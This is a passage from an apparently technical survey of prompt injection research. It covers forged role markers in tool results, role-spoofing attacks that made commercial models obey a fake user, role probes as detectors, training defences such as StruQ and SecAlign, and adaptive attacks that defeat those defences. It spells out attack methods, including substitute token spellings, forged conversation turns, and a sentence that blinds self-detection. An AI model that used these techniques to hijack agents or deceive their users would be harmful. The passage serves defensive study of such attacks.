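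On those three families, the gap was far larger than the 7.1 points Yang and colleagues found for untrusted text already in the user role. The gap also appeared in AgentDojo's multi-step tasks, at 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B over 409 pairs of tasks. On Llama-3.1-8B in the banking environment, splitting the markers cut the attack success rate from 22.5% to 6.7%, while the share of user tasks completed stayed in the same range.

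### Why Qwen3-8B differs

Qwen3-8B was almost as easy to attack with split markers because it responds to their spelling. When Zhan, Song and colleagues capitalised the first letter of each split marker without changing the number of tokens, the success rate for direct harm fell by 39.1 points. The same change shifted the rate by less than 10 points on the other models.

The model's reasoning appears to make up for the missing tokens. By default, Qwen3-8B writes a block of reasoning before it acts. With that block switched off, attacks with reserved markers succeeded slightly more often, but the success rate for split markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, widening the gap from 8.1 points to 49.8. Most of the split-marker attacks that stopped succeeding ended with no tool call. Zhan, Song and colleagues conclude that a reserved marker triggers the response directly, whereas with ordinary text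 the model has to infer that a new message has begun. A general loss of tool-use ability is an unlikely explanation, because it should also have made attacks with reserved markers less successful.

Qwen3-8B's behaviour also explains an earlier result that seemed to contradict the findings of Zhan, Song and colleagues. They report that Deng and colleagues split the role markers into single characters on this model, found that the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%, and concluded that reserved tokens do not matter. When Zhan, Song and colleagues repeated the measurement, the probability fell by 0.14 percentage points on Qwen3-8B but by 39.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B. Even on Qwen3-8B, splitting the markers lowered the attack success rate by 54.2 points.

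They attribute the result to a ceiling effect. The probability was above 99% in every Qwen3-8B case that passed the earlier study's selection rules, so it had almost no room to rise. The measurement as they reproduced it also cannot detect when an attack fails because the model calls no tool, since it supplies the opening of a tool call and then checks which tool the model names.

### What the model responds to in a reserved token

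A model converts each token identifier into a learned vector, which is a list of numbers. Zhan, Song and colleagues kept the forged prompt in place and replaced only the vectors at the marker positions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the vector of the nearest ordinary token worked as well as the real one (98.4% against 98.2%), while the average of the vectors of the marker's own subwords reached only 58.4%. On Qwen3-8B, neither substitute recovered the full effect. The vector of an unrelated reserved token, however, kept the attack at or near full strength on both models. The forgery's effect therefore comes from a property of the vector that other tokens can share, and doesn't require the exact identifier.

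Training on conversations seems to make models susceptible to forged reserved markers. Zhan, Song and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned successors, measuring how strongly each favoured the attacker's tool over the user's. Reserved markers gave the attacker an appreciable advantage on every tuned model but on none of the base models. The researchers suggest that this is because reserved markers appear in training only where a new message really begins. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers did not test it by training a model under different conditions.

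If an ordinary token can stand in for a marker, an attacker can look for one. The researchers' search for such spellings, which had nearly undone their own defence on Llama-3.1-8B, also raised the success rate on the other models:

| Model | No defence | Defence, best of six fixed spellings | Defence, best spelling found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
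| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |

The researchers chose each spelling on one set of cases and measured it on another, so picking the best spelling did not inflate these rates. When the attacker uses the best spelling, keeping reserved tokens out of the email lowers the attack's success rate by between 1.6 and 12.2 points across the four models. The defence is still worth using because it has no downside for ordinary mail and forces the attacker to find a suitable spelling for each model. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run that search before sending an email.

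Many deployments lack even that protection, since the usual tokenizer option leaves tool or reasoning markers exposed in 33 of 67 configurations. Zhan, Song and colleagues tested whether this matters with a forgery that used only such exposed markers to end the tool result and open a fake second one. Reserved tokens raised its success rate by 9.4 to 19.9 points on the four models tested. The attack's success rate was still 18 to 51 points lower than that of a forged system message, so turning the option on stops the stronger attack.

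### Forged markers that remain ordinary text

The form of the attack also affects how much the tokens matter. Zhan, Song and colleagues put a forged assistant message before the attacker's request, and the message reported that the tool call had succeeded. Qwen3-8B then obeyed in about 94% of cases, whether the markers were reserved or split. Edelman and colleagues built on longer forgeries of this kind, which they call role spoofing, and tried them on newer commercial models. They state that the markers reached the models as ordinary text, though outsiders cannot check this for a hosted service.

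Inside a tool result, they wrote a fake reply from the model to the user's first task, a fake new request from the user, and a fake tool call, so that the real marker at the end had something to close. For comparison, they had the real user make the same request openly after the first task. A model may refuse or fail at a task whoever asks for it, and the comparison corrects for that. If the model carries out the attacker's task as often as it does for the real user, the ratio of the two rates is 100%. For more than a hundred random pairs of tasks per model in AgentDojo's office workspace, the results were:

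| Model | Forged user asks | Real user asks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |

On four of the six models, the forged user had nearly the same authority as the real one. Claude Opus 5's figure is above 100%, but the excess is within the margin of error. The ratio isolates the effect of identity, but the rates for the forged user, which range from 22.0% to 61.7%, are more useful to a developer who wants to know how often an attack succeeds.

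These attackers could insert any characters into the tool result without escaping. AgentDojo normally formats tool output as YAML, which escapes some characters. With that format, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4, at 86.6% of the rate for a real user, but failed on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic recommends escaping third-party text in JSON. When the researchers switched to JSON and escaped all quotation marks and line breaks, the attack worked on both models, at 82.6% of the real-user rate for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Claude Opus 5.

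In a simpler test, where the user's task and the attacker's came from the same pool of everyday requests, the forgery succeeded at least 98.5% of the time on five models and 72.5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. About a third of the injected cases involved a sensitive action, such as wiring money or forwarding a document. Most of the others would be unremarkable if the user had asked, so a model trained to spot suspicious instructions is less likely to catch them.

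Edelman and colleagues think their results correct those of Zhan, Song and colleagues, who had found split markers much less effective. The two studies tested different models with different forgeries, so both can be right. A short forgery depends on the reserved token, but a longer one can contain enough other signs of a user turn to work without it.

### Two kinds of evidence about who is speaking

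A model can infer a message's role from its content (style and meaning) and its structure (the markers around it). In genuine conversations, the two nearly always indicate the same role, so training does little to favour the correct rule, which is to trust only reserved tokens.

To test the effects of content and structure separately, Edelman and colleagues asked models whether a quoted snippet came from a tool result. In some tests, they put text from several real messages inside one message, without fake markers. In others, they put fake markers around random web text, whose style gave no clue about its role. Gemini 3.6 Flash was often misled by structure but hardly ever by content, while GPT-5.4 was misled more by content. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they are better evidence that models differ than of how the models rank.

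Training against one kind of forgery did not protect a model against the other. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-27B on this question, one with misleading content and one with fake markers, and tested both on forgeries absent from the training. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Test | Original | Trained on content | Trained on fake markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forgery | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
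| Misleading content | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Fake markers in Qwen's own format | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Fake markers in other formats | 0.0 | 36.2 | 100.0 |

They also trained a very small model on artificial conversations, where they could follow the change step by step. At first the model relied on content. After training against misleading content, it relied on structure and began to treat fake markers as real, though it had previously ignored them. No fake markers had appeared in the last two stages of training, so a rule that treated them as real and a rule that ignored them gave the same answers on every example. Developers who train models mainly on plainly worded injections could produce the same shift, though the experiment can't show that this has happened in any commercial model.

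### Detecting a forged speaker

The application knows the true role of every message, so to detect a forgery it only needs to find out which role the model has assigned to the text. Asking the model directly works unless the attacker anticipates the question. When Edelman and colleagues added one sentence to the forgery telling the model to attribute everything to a tool, detection fell from 100% to 0% on Gemma 4 31B and to 25% on Qwen3.5-27B.

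The proposed mitigation is a role probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations to estimate whether the model is treating each token as tool output. If any token inside a tool result scores as coming from another role, the application flags the whole result. Because the probe takes the highest score in the message, an attacker cannot hide a forgery by surrounding it with harmless text.

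Edelman and colleagues trained the probes on artificial conversations that were filled with random tokens and contained no injections. On both models, the probes detected over 99% of successful forgeries with no false alarms, and did better than classifiers trained on real examples of injections. They also caught every forgery in the test with the added sentence.

The main test used 2,156 clean runs and only those attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts. But the result of "no false alarms" is for the threshold that worked best on the test data itself. A developer has to fix the threshold in advance, and the assistant's mail may include things the test data lacked, such as a pasted chat transcript, which the probe could mistake for a forged conversation. The paper also reports no attack optimised to fool the probe.

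The method requires access to activations, which customers of a hosted model do not have. It also detects only cases where the model mistakes tool text for text from another role. If the stranger simply asks for the payroll mail, and the model recognises the request as tool text but carries it out anyway, the probe will not flag it. When the probe does flag a forgery, the application still has to decide what to do with the other emails in the same tool result. Returning each email as a separate tool result would let the application withhold the stranger's and summarise the rest.

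## Measurements of how models represent roles

Edelman and colleagues used a role probe to detect forged speakers. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, used the same kind of tool to support the broader claim that models identify who is speaking mainly by how a text sounds, and that the role markers around it have little effect. They call this role confusion. If they are right, a stranger who writes an email in the user's style gains some of the user's authority, even when the email is correctly placed inside a tool message and contains no forged marker.

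### How a role probe works

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations without changing the model. For a token with activation $h_t$, the probe gives each role $r$ the probability

$$P(r\mid h_t)=\frac{e^{w_r\cdot h_t+b_r}}{\sum_{s}e^{w_s\cdot h_t+b_s}},$$

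where training sets the weights $w_r$ and the offset $b_r$. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role a token's "Userness", and they define "Toolness" and "Systemness" in the same way. "CoTness", from "chain of thought", is the probability of the role that holds a reasoning model's working notes before its answer.

Ordinary conversations would be poor training data for a probe, because user messages have user tags and also sound like users, so the probe could learn either cue. (A tag here means all the template tokens needed to open or close a role.) Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of web text for each model and wrapped each passage in five tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. This gave 1,250 sequences with about 1.28 million tokens. Because the same words appear under every tag, the probe can learn only the tag's effect on the activations. The researchers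 trained it only on the tokens of the passages, not those of the tags, and added random filler so that a token's position would not reveal its role.

### What the probes found

The first test used a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's. Removing all the tags barely changed the reasoning's score, which was 83%. Putting the whole conversation inside user tags left it at 85%, with a Userness of only 2%.

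Ye and colleagues then used 200 conversations with real user messages to test four models. They moved the text from user tags to tool tags, which resembles an attack through a web page or an email. The average scores for the users' text, in per cent, were:

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 10.1 |
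| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 19.5 |

If the tags alone determined the score, Userness would fall to nearly zero. It fell by 3 to 12 points.

For system text, position had the strongest effect. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, at the hundredth token. Untagged text at the start had a Systemness near 100%, while the real system prompt had about 5%. This may partly reflect how unusual a late system prompt is for that model. Anthropic's mid-conversation system messages depend on training a model to handle late system text. Ye and colleagues did not test whether their result extends to other models.

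They also tested whether the scores predict which attacks succeed. An agent running gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page that contained a command to upload a file of credentials. The researchers kept the command's wording the same but framed it in 212 ways, including plain statements that it came from the user, headers from other models' chat formats, and text with no role cue. They ran 1,000 trials and grouped them by the command's Userness. The attack succeeded in 2% of trials in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. Framings that named the user as the source made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness.

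### From correlation to cause

Userness could predict attack success without causing it. The paper's best evidence for a causal link comes from an attack with forged reasoning, in which untrusted text imitates the model's working notes and argues for compliance. When a language model rewrote each forgery in ordinary prose but kept the argument, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the forged text's CoTness fell from 79% to 29%. Genuine reasoning scored 68%. Changing only the sentence structure lowered CoTness to 42% and attack success to 26%, while changing only the pronouns left them at 75% and 58%.

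This is good evidence that style affects attack success. It is weaker evidence that style does so through CoTness, the representation that the probe measures, because the rewriting could affect CoTness and success separately. The rewriting might also make the argument less forceful. Across 626 attempts, success rose from 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the group with the highest, but those attempts pool the original forgeries with the rewritten ones, so part of the rise reflects the difference between the two versions.

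In a regression on the agent trials that also accounts for the role each framing declared, a 10-point rise in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. At the same Userness, naming the user rather than the assistant as the source still multiplied the odds by about 2.3. The probe therefore seems to miss part of what makes such a framing work.

The probes also covered only four open-weight models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the trials linking Userness to attack success used only gpt-oss-20b. That model followed standard injections in web pages in 26% of cases, while the others in the same attack test, including gpt-oss-120b, did so in 0% to 2%. Yet user-style text inside tool tags had almost the same Userness in both gpt-oss models, so high Userness alone is evidently not enough for an attack to succeed. Ye and colleagues think that models resist familiar attacks because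 they have memorised the patterns. This is plausible, but a model might also represent the true role in a way that the probe does not measure.

A more direct way to test cause is to change the activations and leave the text alone. *How Language Models Choose Sides* reports that pushing activations along a direction that separates system from user can shift a model towards either side's instruction. In one example, the system prompt asked for plain English and the user asked for JSON, and the model returned JSON. A push towards the user's side made it return more elaborate JSON. Some strong pushes towards the system's side produced distorted answers that still passed the automatic check, so counting passes can overstate the benefit.

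Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, found a case where accurate prediction did not give control over the model. Their probe distinguishes a command that the user wants carried out from the same command given as text to summarise. It reached an AUROC of 0.92 on both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, even when the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and role after training. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and 0.5 is chance.

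On AgentDojo, the same role direction separated hijacked runs from resisted ones with an AUROC of up to 0.835. But when Yu and colleagues edited Qwen's activations along that direction in a separate set of 240 Slack attacks, the attack success rate stayed near its baseline of 34.6%. Editing along a direction fitted to the difference between hijacked and resisted runs lowered it to 21.2%. Results for Llama were similar. A role signal's ability to predict which attacks succeed therefore doesn't prove that it controls the outcome. However, an edit at a single token may be too weak to counter the rest of the prompt. The results also don't refute Ye and colleagues, whose probes distinguish chat roles in larger models.

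The direction may also carry information other than role. In another test by Yu and colleagues, one user request needed a weather tool and another a calculator. Copying the first request's value along the role direction into the second changed the choice of tool in 82% to 98% of cases at layers 18 to 22. Both requests were instructions from the user, so a direction that carried only role should not have transferred the choice of tool between them.

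Two nearly identical directions can have different effects. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) studied prompts that attributed a wrong answer to either a cited source or the user. The directions for the two had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. In three models, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the source more than agreement with the user, and removing the user direction did the reverse. Reasoning-style text and reasoning tags could likewise raise the same CoTness score while affecting the model differently. Ye and colleagues allow for this in a footnote that calls the two the same only "up to overlapping linear projections".

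### Role probes as detectors

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested role probes and four other internal signals as injection detectors on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They used 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 benign texts, all in the same template of a trusted task followed by external content. Without a shared template, a detector could score well by recognising the format of the attack prompts.

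Over all attacks, the role probe's AUROC was 0.707 on Qwen and 0.770 on Gemma. A randomly chosen benign text therefore scored higher than a randomly chosen attack about 29% of the time on Qwen and 23% on Gemma. These scores are modest, but the study cannot show how much the matched template lowered them. Gupta and Tembey say they no longer have the exact configuration behind their older scores, so comparing those with the new ones would not isolate the template's effect.

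They also separated the attacks that the model obeyed from those it did not, and compared each group with the same benign texts:

| What the detector measures | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, not obeyed | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, not obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemness of the external content | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention moving from the task to the external content | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
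| Exposure to an injection, learned from agent runs | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Presence of an injection, learned from clean and injected prompts | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Internal concepts related to attacks | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

The role probe scored successful attacks higher than failed ones, as role confusion predicts. The detectors for injections and for attack-related concepts did better on failed attacks, perhaps because obvious injections are easier both to detect and to resist. Developers therefore need a different signal to predict whether an assistant will obey an injection than to find every injection.

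Some of the role probe's advantage on successful attacks may come from how Gupta and Tembey built their collection of attacks. They replaced some failed attacks with successful rewrites that presented the injected instruction as authoritative. These rewrites make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, and their wording could itself raise Systemness.

The scores are worse than the near-perfect detection that Edelman and colleagues reported, but the two studies measured different things. Edelman and colleagues tested only forged conversation turns inside tool results. Gupta and Tembey put the external text in a user message, averaged the Systemness of up to 16 sampled tokens, and used many attacks that did not imitate a system message. Their result is a reason for caution about using role probes as general injection detectors, but it does not show that the earlier finding failed to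 replicate.

A detector that flagged high Userness would probably flag much of the ordinary office mail that the email assistant reads. A colleague's "Could you send me the March figures?" is worded like a user's request, but it is legitimate text in a tool result.

### Style, tags and reserved tokens

Ye and colleagues write that, to a model, "sounding like a role is indistinguishable from being one". Taken literally, this conflicts with the experiments in which Zhan, Song and colleagues kept every character of an attack fixed and changed only whether its markers were reserved tokens. The main comparisons are:

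| Study | What changed | What stayed fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, user text | user tags to tool tags | wording | Userness down 3 to 12 points |
| Ye and colleagues, forged reasoning | style | argument and message role | attack success down 51 points |
| Zhan, Song and colleagues, direct harm | reserved tokens to ordinary ones | characters and token count | attack success down 58 to 60 points on three model families, 8 on Qwen3-8B |
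| Yang and colleagues, system prompt with the task only | reserved tokens to ordinary ones | characters | success of a forged user message down 7 points on average |
| Yang and colleagues, system prompt with a warning | reserved tokens to ordinary ones | characters | success of a forged user message down 48 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 76 on Ministral-3-8B |

The findings conflict partly because the researchers looked at different token positions. Ye and colleagues measured the tokens between the tags but not the tags themselves, while Zhan, Song and colleagues traced the effect of a reserved marker to the learned vector at the marker's own position. Later tokens can attend directly to that vector, so a marker could change what the model does without much changing the Userness of the surrounding text.

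The studies also used different models, and their results mostly agree where the models overlap. Ye and colleagues ran their agent trials on gpt-oss-20b, where Yang and colleagues found that reserved tokens made almost no difference. Their probes also covered a Qwen3 model, and Zhan, Song and colleagues found that the text of the markers accounted for most of the markers' effect on Qwen3-8B. The strongest evidence for reserved tokens comes from Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5, Seed-OSS and Ministral, none of which Ye and colleagues probed.

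How much reserved tokens help depends partly on the wording of the prompt. Yang and colleagues found that they added little when the prompt contained no warning, and the 1,000 agent trials used a prompt of this kind, in which the user asked for a summary without warning about instructions in the page. A model's reasoning can also make up for missing reserved tokens, as it did on Qwen3-8B.

The agent trials also don't control for token identity. As Zhan, Song and colleagues point out, Ye and colleagues changed the visible text and the token identifiers together. One of the five framings with the highest Userness used gpt-oss's own markers, with the role name in capitals. The model's tokenizer turns such markers into reserved tokens by default, so part of that framing's score may come from the reserved tokens rather than from how the framing sounds.

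In the models that Ye and colleagues probed, style affects the representation of a passage far more than the tags around it do. In several other models, a forged boundary made of reserved tokens strongly affects whether the model obeys, even when the style is held constant. The evidence therefore doesn't show that style matters more than tags in general. To compare the two effects directly, researchers could write the same request in two styles, encode its forged markers in two ways, and record both Userness and attack success for all four combinations on one model. If reserved tokens raised attack success but left Userness unchanged, they would be acting through something that the role probe does not measure.

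## Tests of models trained or built to separate instructions from data

Developers can respond to role confusion by training a model to rely on the labels that the composition code supplies, or by changing its architecture so that every token carries a label. To compare the results, researchers need a measure of how well a model separates instructions from data.

### A score for separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, treat a model as a function $g$ with two arguments, an instruction and some data. They take a task $s$, a piece of data $d$ and a probe $x$, which is a short extra instruction, and compare the model's outputs with the probe in each argument:

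$$\mathrm{sep}_p(g)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)\sim p}\,\mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\;g(s+x,\,d)\big).$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of test items, $+$ joins two texts, and $\mathcal{D}$ measures how much two distributions of outputs differ. A model that joined its two arguments into one text would score zero.

Real models have too many possible outputs to compute this exactly, so Zverev and colleagues use probes with a one-word answer. In one item, the task is to classify the sentiment of a text about an unpopular product launch, and the probe is the question of what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has obeyed the probe. Among the cases where the answer appears when the probe is in the instruction, the practical separation score is the fraction where it does not appear when the probe is in the data. Suppose a model gives the answer in 80 of 100 cases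 with the probe in the instruction, and in 60 of those 80 with the probe in the data. Its separation score is 20/80, or 25%, and its utility is 80/100, or 80%.

On 9,160 such items, with the system message as instruction and the user message as data, nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. The test is partly unfair, since the models are trained to obey users. A prompt stating which part was data raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3%, but raised the average of seven open models only from 37.5% to 52.6%. Fine-tuning raised those seven to about 96% but lowered their average utility from 67.8% to 50.0%. The fine-tuned Llama-2 answered only 16.5% of the probes in its system message, down from 83.3%. Those probes were legitimate instructions, so the model had apparently learned in part to ignore stray questions wherever they appeared.

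The score is an average over harmless probes that nobody designed to be persuasive. It therefore measures how a model typically behaves, and is only weak evidence of how well the model resists an attacker who chooses $x$.

### StruQ

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) proposes that applications send a model the prompt and the data as two separate inputs. Fixed code joins them with delimiters made of five reserved tokens. Before that, a filter repeatedly deletes the delimiters' strings from the data until none remain. One pass is not enough because a deletion can create a new match. For example, removing "abc" from "aabcbc" leaves "abc". Each deletion shortens the text, so the filter must eventually stop. It also deletes double hash signs, which would strip the markers from some Markdown headings in ordinary mail.

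For training, Chen and colleagues started from base models, which continue text but have had no training in following instructions. They left half of the examples unchanged. In a quarter, they added a second instruction at the end of the data. In the remaining quarter, a fake answer with imitation delimiters came before the second instruction. The target $y_w$ was always the answer to the real prompt, and the loss for an input $x$ was the usual one:

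$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StruQ}}=-\log p(y_w\mid x).$$

The tests ran defended versions of Llama-7B and Mistral-7B on 208 items whose data ended with an order to print a fixed phrase. Handwritten attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time, compared with up to 96% on the undefended models. Nine variants of misspelled delimiters succeeded at most 1% of the time. Attacks optimised by a program for each item succeeded much more often. One method, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the injection, succeeded in 9% of cases on Llama and 36% on Mistral. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the model's gradients to choose a suffix of often meaningless tokens, succeeded in 58% of cases on Llama and 56% on Mistral. The defence hardly changed the quality of ordinary answers.

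### SecAlign

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argued in *SecAlign* that StruQ's loss was too weak because it rewards the secure answer without directly penalising the insecure one. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^L$ possible answers of length $L$, so raising the probability of one does little to lower that of another.

SecAlign therefore trains on triples of an injected input $x$, a desirable answer $y_w$ and an undesirable answer $y_l$. In one example, the prompt asks for a Python function, and the data describes a test for prime numbers, followed by the injected question "Do dinosaurs exist?" The desirable answer is the function, and the undesirable one is that dinosaurs are extinct. The triples need no hand labelling because each injected question comes from another training item that already has an answer.

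The loss comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training models on pairs of better and worse answers. It depends on how far training has moved the log-probability of each answer $y$:

$$c(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

$\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ those of the model before training. The loss is then

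$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SecAlign}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[c(y_w)-c(y_l)]\big),$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed scaling factor and the function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start the two models are identical, both changes are zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the desirable answer by 5 and lowers that of the undesirable one by 25. With $\beta=0.1$, the input to $\sigma$ becomes 3 and the loss falls to about 0.05. Beyond that there is little left to gain, which keeps the model from drifting far from its starting point.

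With SecAlign, the best optimised attack succeeded in 1% of cases on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 8% on Llama3-8B-Instruct, compared with 27% and 45% under StruQ. Handwritten attacks never succeeded, and general answer quality did not fall. *May I have your Attention?* (2025), a paper on attacks that exploit the architecture of such models, reports that SecAlign filters special tokens out of the data, as StruQ does. The filter covers only the delimiters, so the rest of the defence depends on what the model has learned.

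### Position and task type in place of role

SecAlign can make a model much worse at ordinary tasks, a problem its first tests did not reveal. When Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, applied it to Llama-3.3-70B, the share of AgentDojo tasks that the model completed when not under attack fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

Part of the cause was that SecAlign always put injections at the end of the data during training, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction in the last message. In an agent, that instruction is often the user's request. In one AgentDojo case, the system message gave several rules, the user then asked the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, and the model returned an empty answer. An email assistant has the same layout, with the developer's rules first and the user's question after them. The original tests could not reveal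 this failure because they measured answer quality on single instructions.

Meta-SecAlign puts 45% of the training injections at the start of the data and 45% at the end. The other 10% imitate finished conversation turns and stay at the end. Untrusted text gets its own message role, "input". The undefended model writes both answers in each training pair, one to the clean input and one to the injected instruction alone, so that training does not teach it another model's style. With these self-written answers, moving some injections to the start raised AgentDojo utility from 15.5% to 84.5%. With the same placement but answers from an old OpenAI model, utility stayed at 15.5%. The undefended model scored 59.8%, but the gain over it is specific to Llama-3.3. On three other models, utility fell by one to two points.

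Fine-tuned models may also learn other shortcuts. According to Zhan, Song and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that these models may identify a role by the type of task or by closeness to the start of the text. If the trusted instruction comes first in every training example, a model that obeys whatever comes early gives the same answers as one that obeys the system message, so the training loss does not favour the correct rule. If trusted instructions always set one kind of task, an injected task of that kind may gain authority. Position had a similar effect in the probes of Ye and colleagues, where untagged text at the start of a conversation registered almost entirely as system text.

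Wang and colleagues countered this by marking the boundaries between roles in the position identifiers, the numbers that give each token's place in the sequence. The composition code could, for example, number the system message from 1 to 40 and start the next message at 500. No typed character can create such a jump. The model must still be trained to treat the jump as a boundary between roles, as with any other label.

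### Labels inside the token vectors

Reserved delimiters mark only the start and end of a message, so a model has to keep track of what kind of text lies between them. Two architectural changes instead label every token.

*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) gives each token $x_m$ a level $h_m$ from 0 to 3, according to its source, and adds a vector for that level to the token's own:

$$e_m=E^{\text{Tok}}[x_m]+E^{\text{Seg}}[h_m].$$

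The four level vectors start without meaning, and the model learns them along with its other parameters during supervised fine-tuning. *ASIDE* (2025) instead uses a fixed rotation $R$, which has no learned parameters. An instruction token keeps its vector $e$, and a data token gets $Re$. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the data tokens' vectors keep the same relations to one another but point in different directions from the instruction tokens' vectors.

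With either method, the words "forward the payroll mail" reach the first layer as different vectors depending on whether the user or a stranger wrote them. No text an attacker types can remove this difference, but nothing in either method stops the later layers from learning to ignore it.

*ASIDE* measures separation with the data set of Zverev and colleagues, which involves no attacker. In attack tests by Yang and colleagues, ASIDE resisted almost all the attacks but lost some accuracy, while a model with learned role vectors still often followed forged system messages. Those attacks were fixed in advance, so the tests don't show how either design would fare against an attacker who adapts.

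The methods ask different things of the composition code and of training:

| Method | The composition code supplies | Training supplies | True for every input |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | prompt and data separately, reserved delimiters, a filter | a base model tuned on clean and injected examples | no delimiter string in the data |
| SecAlign | the same | pairs of secure and insecure answers | no delimiter string in the data |
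| Meta-SecAlign | untrusted text in an input role | pairs with injections at both ends, in the model's own words | the assigned role, if the template library keeps messages apart |
| Position identifiers | role boundaries in the token numbering | fine-tuning with that numbering | the boundaries in the numbering |
| Segment embeddings | a level for each token | one vector per level | the right vector added to each token |
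| ASIDE | a label, instruction or data, for each token | a model that has learned with rotated vectors | a rotated vector for each data token |

Every entry in the last column concerns the model's input. None of them limits what the model does with it.

### Adaptive attacks

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences against attackers who adapt to the defence and have plenty of computing power. In each round of their automated attacks, a program proposes injections, scores the defended model's responses, and uses the scores to write better injections. One version uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the injections, and another uses a language model to modify the most promising candidates.

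The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against StruQ in every case tested, usually by imitating a system prompt at the start of the data. Meta-SecAlign's reported attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks was 2%, but the search attack raised it to 96%. Defences that only change the prompt did no better. Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and against repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, but the search attack beat each of them more than 95% of the time. One successful injection presented the attacker's steps as a credential check required before the user's task, and repeating the task does not rule out such a check. The twelve defences tested did not include segment embeddings or ASIDE.

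The gap between 2% and 96% follows from what each test measures. Let $q_i(a)$ be the probability that the injected text $a$ succeeds in case $i$. A static benchmark picks a text $a_i$ for each case in advance, while an adaptive attacker searches a large set $A$ for the best one:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(a_i)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a\in A} q_i(a).$$

The left side can be close to zero while the right side is close to one. Training on known attacks widens the gap because it lowers $q_i$ for the kinds of text that a benchmark contains. Fixed attacks also use the same wording for every task. When a language model wrote injections against StruQ, 68% of them were closely related in meaning to the real instruction.

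Where the injection is placed also matters. The *StruQ* and *SecAlign* tests put it at the end of the data, treating this as the best position for attackers. But the end may be the easiest place to defend for a model that has learned to ignore the last instruction.

An adaptive success rate shows that a working attack text exists and that someone with enough attempts can find it, but it does not predict how often real attacks will work. A stranger who emails a hosted assistant may never see how it responds, and so has no scores to learn from. If the assistant runs on an open-weight model, however, the stranger can search for a working text offline. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the search attack succeeded in 69%, while the participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

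The *Meta-SecAlign* paper now states that its models remain vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks. Its own GCG tests on Llama-3.3-70B already suggested this, with attacks succeeding in 47.1% of cases against Meta-SecAlign and 53.8% against SecAlign, compared with 98.1% against the undefended model.

### Training against strong attacks

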